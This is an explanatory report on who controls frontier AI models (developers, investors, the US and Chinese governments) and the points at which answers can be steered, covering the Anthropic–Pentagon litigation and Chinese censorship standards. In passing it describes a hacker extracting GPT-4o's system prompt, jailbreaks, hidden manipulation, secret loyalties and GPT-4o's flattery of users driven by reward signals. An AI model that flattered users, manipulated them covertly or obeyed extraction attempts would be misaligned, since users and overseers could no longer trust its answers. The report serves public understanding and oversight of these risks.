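# Who controls frontier AI and how different controllers would shape its answers

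## What it means to control an AI model and steer its answers

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its rival Anthropic, let people type messages to such a model. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models, and a handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build them. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites a Reuters survey of six countries in which weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% of respondents in 2024 to 34% in 2025, and seeking information was the most common use.

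A controller is a person or organization that can decide on a model's training, instructions, filters or release. The most obvious example is the company that builds the model, but a government that can give that company orders is also a controller. Steering means deliberately changing a model's answers to serve the controller's aims.

### Six places to change an answer

A model goes through several stages before a user sees a reply, and a controller can intervene at any of them. The stages differ considerably in who has access to them and how much outsiders can see.

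| Point of control | Who can reach it | How fast a change takes effect | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The developer; indirectly, anyone who publishes a great deal of text | Months, with the next model | Almost nothing, unless the developer publishes the data |
| Post-training | The developer; for downloadable models, anyone with enough computing power | Weeks to months | The changed behaviour, and whatever rules the developer publishes |
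| System prompt | The developer, and businesses that build on the model | Hours | Nothing officially in many products, though prompts leak |
| Search results | Whoever runs the search; anyone who publishes a web page | As soon as the search index changes | Links, where the chatbot shows them, but not the ranking |
| Output filters | Whoever hosts the model | At once | A vanishing answer is obvious; other blocks look like ordinary refusals |
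| Access | The developer; governments | At once | A ban is public; a private arrangement may not be |

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and gains its knowledge of the world in the process. Developers filter that text. Crude filters drop pages that contain listed words or come from listed sites, and subtler ones use a second model to score each page. Ball and Hackemann point out that either kind can remove a viewpoint as easily as it removes spam. The model then cannot repeat what was in the text it was never trained on, unless someone supplies it later. Pretraining is also the slowest and most expensive stage to interfere with, so a controller who wants a different answer within a week has to use another method. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training times for frontier models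 have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and sees economic reasons for runs to stop growing at around nine months.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant by teaching it how to behave, what to refuse and what tone to take. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal replies. It then has the model write its own replies, scores them on reward signals such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Whoever chooses the signals and their weights therefore controls much of the model's behaviour. A controller could also steer the model by picking raters sympathetic to its views. Some developers train against a written set of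 principles, which is quicker to edit than a large set of ratings. Anthropic publishes its principles in *Claude's Constitution*, where Askell and Carlsmith set out the values the company trains Claude towards and add that it may also use some narrower training guidelines that it does not publish broadly.

The system prompt consists of standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. Changing it can be much faster than replacing the model, as an episode at OpenAI in April 2025 shows. On 24 and 25 April the company rolled out a post-trained update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, without announcing it beforehand, because it expected the change to be subtle. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them excessively. Late on Sunday the 27th, OpenAI rewrote the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took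 about 24 hours. Outsiders could compare the old and new prompts only through a leak. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the model into revealing its instructions, and Willison (2025) published the two versions side by side. The earlier version told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference.

Businesses that build products on a model, known as operators, also write system prompts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behaviour, gives OpenAI's instructions priority over the operator's, and the operator's over the user's. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know the other instructions exist. In one example, an operator tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the reply OpenAI marks as correct is an unqualified no with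 supporting arguments.

Many chatbots also search the web and write from what they find. OpenAI wants its models to treat web pages as untrusted, so they should not obey commands hidden in them. This rule offers little protection against pages that are merely one-sided. The search provider chooses which pages the model sees, and the developer can train the model to trust some kinds of sources over others. Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic might issue guidelines on how to weigh search results.

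Output filters are separate programs that read a finished reply and block it if it breaks a rule (similar programs screen the question). They do not change the model's knowledge. Ball and Hackemann retell a case in which Financial Times journalists watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

The last decision is who gets which model. A government can ban a model from its territory. A developer can hold one back or sell some customers a different version. Anthropic, for example, has specialised models that do not fully fit its constitution, according to Askell and Carlsmith. Developers have less control over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Whoever downloads one can remove the filters, write a new system prompt and redo some of the post-training. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models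 have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

### The same methods in other hands

Ball and Hackemann's central claim is that these techniques work the same way whatever purpose they serve. In their subtitle, they accuse researchers in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, of "unintentionally building a censor's toolkit". The same training method that teaches a model to withhold bomb-making instructions can teach it to withhold a historical fact, and improvements to classifiers make them better at catching both. Every advance in control therefore helps whoever controls the model. Ball and Hackemann think the controllers that matter at scale are AI companies and states, which can compel those companies by law. They base their claim that misuse is already happening mainly on Chinese censorship and on Grok, the chatbot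 from Elon Musk's company.

They also give the main reply, which is that alignment research should continue because the same methods keep models from helping criminals and harming vulnerable users, and because failures will do more harm as AI systems act with less supervision. The GPT-4o episode supports them. OpenAI's quickest way to stop the model from validating people's worst impulses was to give it new hidden instructions, the same tool a censor would use.

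Other critics might find the warning overblown, because a government bent on censorship can ban foreign models, and liberal democracies have courts and laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, that forbid manipulative systems. Ball and Hackemann answer that such laws work only where a state is willing and able to enforce them, and that in the United States the constitutional protection of free speech may partly shield a company that slants its own model. Libertarian critics make the opposite complaint, that developers should not police what adults read at all. They see jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, as a safeguard, much as VPNs are for people behind a national firewall.

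The dual-use argument seems right about what the tools can do, though a collection of cases cannot show how often anyone uses them this way. If the argument is right, nobody can recognise steering by its technique, so people have to look at the controller's purpose and openness instead.

### Steering and its lookalikes

Steering is disclosed if the controller tells users about it and covert if the controller hides it. Steering doesn't require false statements. OpenAI's rules forbid the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selective emphasis or omission, and refusing to engage with a controversial topic. A human controller could use these methods equally well.

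Some disclosures are easier for users to notice than others. A sentence deep inside a long policy document is public, but few users will read it. OpenAI's rule for local censorship laws is much stricter. Where a law forces an omission, each reply must include the type of information missing and the reason.

A model can also have an inherited slant, a lean that comes from the training data without anyone at the developer intending it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for the source of this slant in three model families whose training data is open to inspection. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 6.3 to one. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated very strongly with the stances in the models' answers (r = 0.88, where 1 would be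 a perfect match), and the correlation was already present in most of the base models. Eight issues is a small number, and a correlation cannot prove that the documents caused the answers, but the result is what one would expect if models picked up political leanings from their training data.

Published policies are harder to separate from steering, because a safety rule also deliberately changes the answers. They differ in whom the rule serves. Refusing to help with a poison protects third parties, while refusing to discuss the company's lawsuits would protect the company. Real policies mix the two purposes. OpenAI names protecting itself from legal and reputational harm as one of the three goals of its rules, and Askell and Carlsmith say that Anthropic's narrower guidelines reflect commercial viability, among other things. A published rule that serves the controller counts as disclosed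 steering. Ball and Hackemann define misuse more narrowly, as control that violates internationally recognised human rights, or that serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest it.

Publishing the rules for a model is still useful because a public target helps people tell bugs from intended behavior, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) points out. OpenAI also promises there that it will never use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, and outsiders can hold it to that promise. But the rules describe only the model, so they don't cover other parts of the product, such as monitoring and policy enforcement.

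The last case that can be mistaken for control is an outsider using a chatbot as a tool. A propagandist who has a chatbot write a hundred articles doesn't change the answers that other people get. The developer's usage policy, which sets rules on what customers may do with the model, covers this kind of use.

An invented example puts the distinctions to work. Suppose that a screenshot goes round in which a chatbot, asked about a president whose police have shot strikers, replies that his years in office "brought growth, though some observers have raised concerns". At least four things could have produced it:

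- Most of what the model read about the president came from the business press, which cared about growth. This is inherited slant.
- The developer has a published rule that the model should speak with restraint about all living politicians. This is a policy, and anyone can look it up.
- The president's office leaned on the developer, which quietly added a line to the system prompt. This is covert steering.
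- The person who took the screenshot had first told the chatbot to be gentle, and cropped that part out. No controller did anything.

Some of these explanations are easy to test. Asking the plain question again several times would expose a cropped screenshot. Asking about ten comparable presidents would show whether the model is restrained about all of them, as it should be if it is following a general rule. If it is gentle only with this one, inherited slant and covert steering both remain possible. More questions to the chatbot may never show which it is, but a leaked prompt or a letter from the president's office would.

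### Why a slanted answer does not name a controller

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tried to find the stage at which a slant enters by comparing the base and post-trained versions of seven small open-weight models. They wrote 79 short accounts of clashes between two countries (for example, one country shoots down the other's aircraft after it strays over the border) and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also reversed the question and swapped the order of the countries to cancel out quirks of wording. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training, all three Western models had moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models had moved towards it. The biggest shift was in Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which went from neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

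This doesn't necessarily contradict Ceron and colleagues, who asked about domestic policy rather than international disputes. A model could easily inherit its views on welfare and acquire its views on China later. The geopolitical result is also less firm than the paper's title suggests. With only seven models, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in eight, although a test that also counts the size of the shifts gives stronger support. Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-Chinese. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that the base models may have had leanings that a forced choice between two letters didn't reveal.

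Even if the finding holds, it identifies the stage at which the slant arose, but not whether anyone intended it. Alibaba's staff may have followed an instruction, hired raters who shared their views, or reused text that was already slanted. Similarly, when GPT-4o began flattering users in April 2025, an observer could have plausibly argued that OpenAI had designed it to do so to keep them coming back. OpenAI's own explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but together they weakened the signal that had held flattery in check. OpenAI is an interested party, but the flattering replies alone could not have shown which explanation was right. A slant may not even have an obvious source in what anyone wanted. *Value Leakage* (2026) presents evidence that a model's own values can influence its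 answers, and in one of its two tests the models' written reasoning mostly contained no mention of a possible bias.

Slant is hard to detect because political bias often consists of an extra caveat here and a tougher question there. Each is defensible on its own, so, as *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) argues, the pattern appears only across many answers. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) sorted such behaviour into ten kinds of "hidden intention", from strategic vagueness to commercial and political manipulation, and found at least one example of each kind in every deployed model they tested for it. They stress that these can arise by accident in training as well as by design. When they built automatic detectors, the simpler ones did poorly on unfamiliar subjects. For several kinds, they scored below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 that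 penalises both misses and false alarms.

Detection is even harder when steered answers are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a controller steers one in a thousand of a model's answers, and a detector catches 90% of the steered answers but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of a million answers, it would flag 900 that were steered and 49,950 that were not. Fewer than 2% of the flagged answers would be steered, and an auditor, someone who systematically tests a model's outputs, would have to read them all to find out which.

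### Four scenarios and four questions

The controllers that people worry about want different things. A state that wants stability would gain if a model avoided a few subjects or answered blandly on them, and it can threaten a company's licence to get this. A company that wants sales would gain if a model recommended its products, or one credit card or loan over another. Srivastav and colleagues imagine a cooking assistant that names a branded appliance without mentioning the sponsor. A group that wants cultural change, whether an owner, a party or a religious movement, would care more about the model's vocabulary and which views it presents as normal. An intelligence agency would want influence that nobody traces back to it, possibly through a secret loyalty, which is an undisclosed tendency that someone has put into a model to advance one actor's interests. Because the agency would try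 to avoid any visible slant, not finding one would be weaker evidence that it hadn't interfered than it would be for a company seeking sales.

Four questions apply to each controller. The first is whether it can reach any of the six points, either directly or by giving orders to someone who can. The second is whether it has a motive, and a law, a contract or a public statement is better evidence of that than a guess about what the controller must want. The third is whether its influence shows in the outputs. Comparing outputs before and after a known intervention gives much stronger evidence than a single snapshot, because a slant that was already there needs another explanation. The fourth is how the outputs affect users. An audit of answers cannot show this, so researchers have to measure people, for instance by recording what they believe before and after a conversation, as *DISARM-ing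 the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) does with a chatbot built to manipulate.

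## Who can give orders to the companies that build frontier models

A controller who wants different answers from a model needs the people who train it to cooperate. Formal authority can secure that cooperation, since shareholders elect directors, directors appoint a chief executive, and the chief executive tells staff what to do. Leverage can also secure it from a company that would rather refuse. Different people may hold authority and leverage, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The directors used their authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman had the job back, and three of the four directors who dismissed him had left the board.

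### Three kinds of owner

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual division of votes. The seven co-founders jointly own a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. Holders of ordinary shares split the other 49.9%. The company warned these investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

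According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the founders' share decides only three of the company's seven directors. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. The trustees also choose their own successors. The current four are a global-health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The trust looks more like a good-governance body than an AI safety body to Mowshowitz (2026), who also concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule it if the employees side with them. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days, and the trust would then have more power than the founders.

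Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but neither stake carries a vote on general matters. Like other suppliers, they get their leverage from contracts. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its share sale raised about $117 billion. Some suppliers also help finance the computing they provide. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Broadcom charges 9% interest on $42 billion of notes that cover chip rent, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

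Zinner points out that the existence of such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to put pressure on Anthropic. The terms suggest that a supplier acting as a lender would press for revenue, and it would have no obvious reason to care how Claude describes an election. Suppliers that are also rivals might have other motives. Google builds its own frontier models, and Anthropic also rents computing from SpaceX's xAI division, under terms that let either side leave on 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook (2026).

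In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized as a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic. This is a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' returns. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, which is a strong check on paper, but largely the same people sat on both boards, so they were mostly overseeing themselves. At the time of the change, the foundation owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, though later funding rounds have altered both figures.

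xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. Elon Musk runs SpaceX and holds most of its votes, and no trust or foundation stands between Musk and the engineers.

The companies' structures differ mainly in how many people would have to go along with an order to steer the model. At xAI, one person can give the order. Anthropic's chief executive could give it too, but the trust's directors could dismiss the chief executive for it if they found out. The voting rules determine who picks the directors and don't directly cover a model's answers. A board would probably hear about a hidden line in a system prompt only if an employee reported it.

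### What a government can do without owning anything

| Power | What it lets a government do | How far the United States had gone by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | Refuse to buy a model unless the developer accepts conditions | Requires "any lawful use" clauses in military contracts, and has neutrality rules for the models it buys |
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners get a product | Put temporary controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 |
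| Pre-release testing | Examine a model before the public gets it | Invites developers to take part voluntarily |
| Licensing | Forbid release without a permit | Has no general federal licence for models, whereas China requires registration of public chatbots |
| Emergency powers | Compel a company to supply the government | Threatened Anthropic with them in February 2026 |
| Seizure | Take over the company or its property | Has not tried it on a frontier developer |

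The voluntary testing comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers can offer the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), none of these provisions authorizes a mandatory licence or permit.

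An official who ran these tests would learn how well a model can hack but very little about how it discusses politics. The order gives the official no right to change the model, but it gives the government a say in who gets early access if the developer agrees to take part. How freely a developer can decline is debatable, since the same administration had tried to drive one developer out of all federal business three months earlier.

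Companies can also push back. In May the White House called off a signing ceremony for a broader version of the AI executive order at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump explained, "I didn't like certain aspects of it."

The export controls on Anthropic's models that June also affected access. Controls of this kind determine which foreigners may use a product without changing its answers. They can still hurt a company that sells worldwide, so a government can offer to lift them in exchange for something it wants.

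Pre-release testing gives officials information about unreleased models. News reports in November 2026 described requests for staff at the federal AI testing centre to report informally to the White House. Informal reporting would leave less of a record than a published assessment, and political staff could learn about these models through it. The news reports are evidence of interest in what the testers know, but they do not show that anyone in the White House asked for a model's answers to be changed.

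### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" demand

The fullest account of a government trying to make a frontier developer obey is the ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and had a dedicated version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. In July 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software would choose and strike targets without a human decision.

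That autumn the Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with such tools in mind.

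Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it didn't, the Department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to supply the government. The judge later said these threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

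Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even unrelated ones. The Department made a formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

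Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon contract, but the attempt to scare away its other customers threatened the company. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The contract was worth $200 million, about one day's revenue by the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $16.8 billion by Mowshowitz's account.

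### What two courts made of the sabotage fear

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Congress requires challenges under one of them to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one there and one in California. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, suspended the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

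Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. Lin found that Anthropic could not do this. Once Anthropic hands over a model for military use, it cannot access, change or shut down the model, or see the Department's prompts. Each new version is an entirely new model, which the Department and its cloud providers test before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It then argued that Anthropic could not be trusted, because it might secretly alter a model before delivery. The district court noted that the record contained no explanation of why testing would miss such a change.

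Testing is a weaker safeguard than the ruling implies, because Srivastav and colleagues' detectors did so badly on unfamiliar subjects. But that weakness applies to every supplier, so it can't explain why the Department singled out Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government wanted to punish Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She held that this violated the First Amendment, and that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before it acted.

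On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 for the Department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (No. 26-1049, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, was more concerned with whether the Department could rely on Claude to follow instructions than with secret sabotage. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation.

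Lin had looked at what appear to be some of the same incidents and considered them less serious. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had run into refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a question. Amodei told the Department before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

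Differences in the wording of the two laws explain part of the disagreement. The law before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while the other covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one. A supplier that openly limits its own product fits the second description more easily. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. She objected that the majority's reading would catch any contractor willing to enforce limits that the Department found unreasonable. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, agreed with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the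 Range of Activities* (2026).

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin saw retaliation for speech, while Katsas saw a buyer turning away a supplier that had refused an essential term. They were partly judging different acts, because Lin also reviewed the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors, and the appeals court dealt only with the Department's own supply chain.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company warned of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects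 the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The wider ban and the boycott remain unlawful under Lin's ruling.

### Which side had the better case

The Department's best argument does not depend on sabotage. Commanders need to know beforehand that their software will work, and elected governments, rather than software companies, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Michael stated in the litigation that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it is a serious practical objection. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize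 the government and turn down its business. His complaint is that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. (Thayer's think tank, the America First Policy Institute, is close to the administration.)

Anthropic could accept most of this and still object to its treatment. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department switch suppliers, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. The Department had cleared the company for top secret work while the two limits were in place. In April, senior White House officials were discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with Amodei, and the NSA, part of the Department, had reportedly begun to use it. Officials who feared that the company would poison its software would hardly have acted this way.

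The Department therefore had a good case for replacing Claude, but a weak case for telling a company that supplies boots to the army to stop using Claude for accounting.

### Control without nationalization

Some people expect governments to gain control of frontier developers without buying or seizing them, a process sometimes called soft nationalization. They argue that no state will let private companies decide how it uses a technology with such military importance. Outright nationalization would be slow and expensive, and it could drive away the staff who make the company valuable. But a government is already a customer, controls exports and security clearances, and can threaten to use emergency powers. A company that depends on the government's goodwill in several of these areas will start to comply before anyone gives an order. The company would still be privately owned, but officials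 would make the decisions they cared about.

The events of 2026 offer some support for this. Within three days of the February meeting, a disagreement over contract terms became a threat to Anthropic's whole business. The company asked the D.C. Circuit for emergency relief in March, and in April the judges refused, weighing the military's needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers.

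One objection is that the attempt largely failed. Anthropic did not give in, Lin suspended the broadest measures within a month, and investors later put more than $100 billion into the company. Another is that the government also needs the developers. It was seeking help with Mythos while defending its ban in court, and technology executives appear to have got the June order narrowed. A third is that the government doesn't act as a single controller, since some agencies were seeking out Anthropic while others were removing its products.

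The objections do not account for competition between developers. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A government that can choose between several suppliers needs only one to agree. That makes soft nationalization more plausible for military uses, where the state is the customer and can set the terms. The argument is weaker for public chatbots, because a company's willingness to supply the army doesn't help the government there if everyone else uses a different model.

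The Department's demand concerned what the military could do with Claude. The two limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and deleting them would not have changed Claude's answers to the public. To change what Claude tells a student about a war, someone at Anthropic would have to retrain it, rewrite its system prompt or add a filter. The ban and the designation punished the company and shut it out of contracts, but neither let officials require such changes. The Defense Production Act might have let them, but Hegseth only threatened to use it, and whether it could force a developer to retrain a model is an open legal question.

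The appeals ruling does give the government an indirect way to influence how models are trained. Katsas included the values that Anthropic trains into Claude among the restrictions that make Claude hard to rely on, so a developer that wants military business now has a reason to train a more obedient model. The public would notice only if the developer used the same model for everyone, and Anthropic already keeps a separate version for national security customers.

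## Models built to protect a government: the case of China

Unlike the American officials in the dispute with Anthropic, Chinese officials have clear legal power over what a model tells the public. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must keep certain political content out of its answers and test the model for such content before launch. The steering is disclosed in that anyone can read the rules, but it is harder to notice in a single conversation because the rules do not require replies to indicate what was left out.

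### What a developer must do to pass

The Chinese central government regulates generative AI mainly through its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. Seven bodies issued the measures, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Public Security. Article 4 requires generative AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and forbids content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines "national unity and social stability". The same article also bans obscenity, ethnic hatred and fake information.

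Other articles make this enforceable. The provider is legally responsible, as the content's producer, for what its model generates. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain the model and report it. Inspectors can ask where the training data came from and how staff labelled it. Officials can suspend a service that refuses to make corrections and have technical measures taken against foreign services that break the rules. The rules exempt companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China.

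*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out the details. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the new standard. It lists 31 risks, eight of them under the heading of socialist core values. The first three of those eight are subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism.

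A developer must first sample each source of training text before collecting from it, and drop the source if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters everything it has collected. Assessors check at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96% must be clean. The developer must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week. The finished model then goes through three tests.

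| What the test checks | Minimum size of the question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers are clean |
| Whether the model refuses forbidden questions | 500 questions | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers permitted questions | 500 questions | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

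A model that refused every question about China would fail, because the permitted questions must cover China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". The model can refuse only 15 of a sample of 300 permitted questions. The developer therefore has to teach it to discuss these subjects acceptably, which is harder than teaching it to refuse. The standard sets out how to build the question banks but does not include the questions.

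Providers then register under a "dual filing" rule, filing their algorithms with the central CAC and their generative AI service with its provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Officials in Beijing say a filing there takes two months on average (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national process, 446 of them that year (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). The total had reached 796 by the end of February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*, 2026), and the CAC added another 72 for March and April. A business that builds an app on a model already on file needs only a local registration. Live products must display the model's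 name and filing number.

After launch, providers must also screen what users type, suspend people who repeatedly enter forbidden material, employ monitoring staff, and reassess the model after each important update.

Chinese regulators check models' political answers. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* cites a finding by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that CAC teams audited models for "appropriate" responses to politically sensitive questions. It also quotes the CAC's report on a campaign that ran from April to July 2025. In that report, the CAC says that the developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and that the security company 360 and another firm improved their software for blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from the controller that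 obtained the changes.

China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, though much of it concerned a different duty, the labelling of AI-generated content. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC penalized apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations. In September the CAC published a new governance framework that extends oversight to AI agents and open-source models. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025) describes plans for further rules on chatbots that imitate people. How strictly officials apply the whole standard is uncertain. Its English translators at Georgetown University doubt that officials can enforce the most demanding parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

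### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu's study, published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, is the standard comparison of Chinese models with foreign ones. They took 145 questions about Chinese politics from three sources: events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015. They put each question to nine models, in 100 separate conversations for almost all of them.

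On the Chinese-language questions, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The other models, three versions of GPT and two of Llama, each refused less than 3% of the time. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

The results on accuracy are less clear-cut. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed the key facts completely, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models, but Baichuan and ChatGLM did no worse than GPT. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another, asked about internet censorship, replied that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and left out the Great Firewall. The description of Liu could be an ordinary hallucination caused by a lack of training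 data about him, but a lack of data is a less likely explanation for the reply about censorship.

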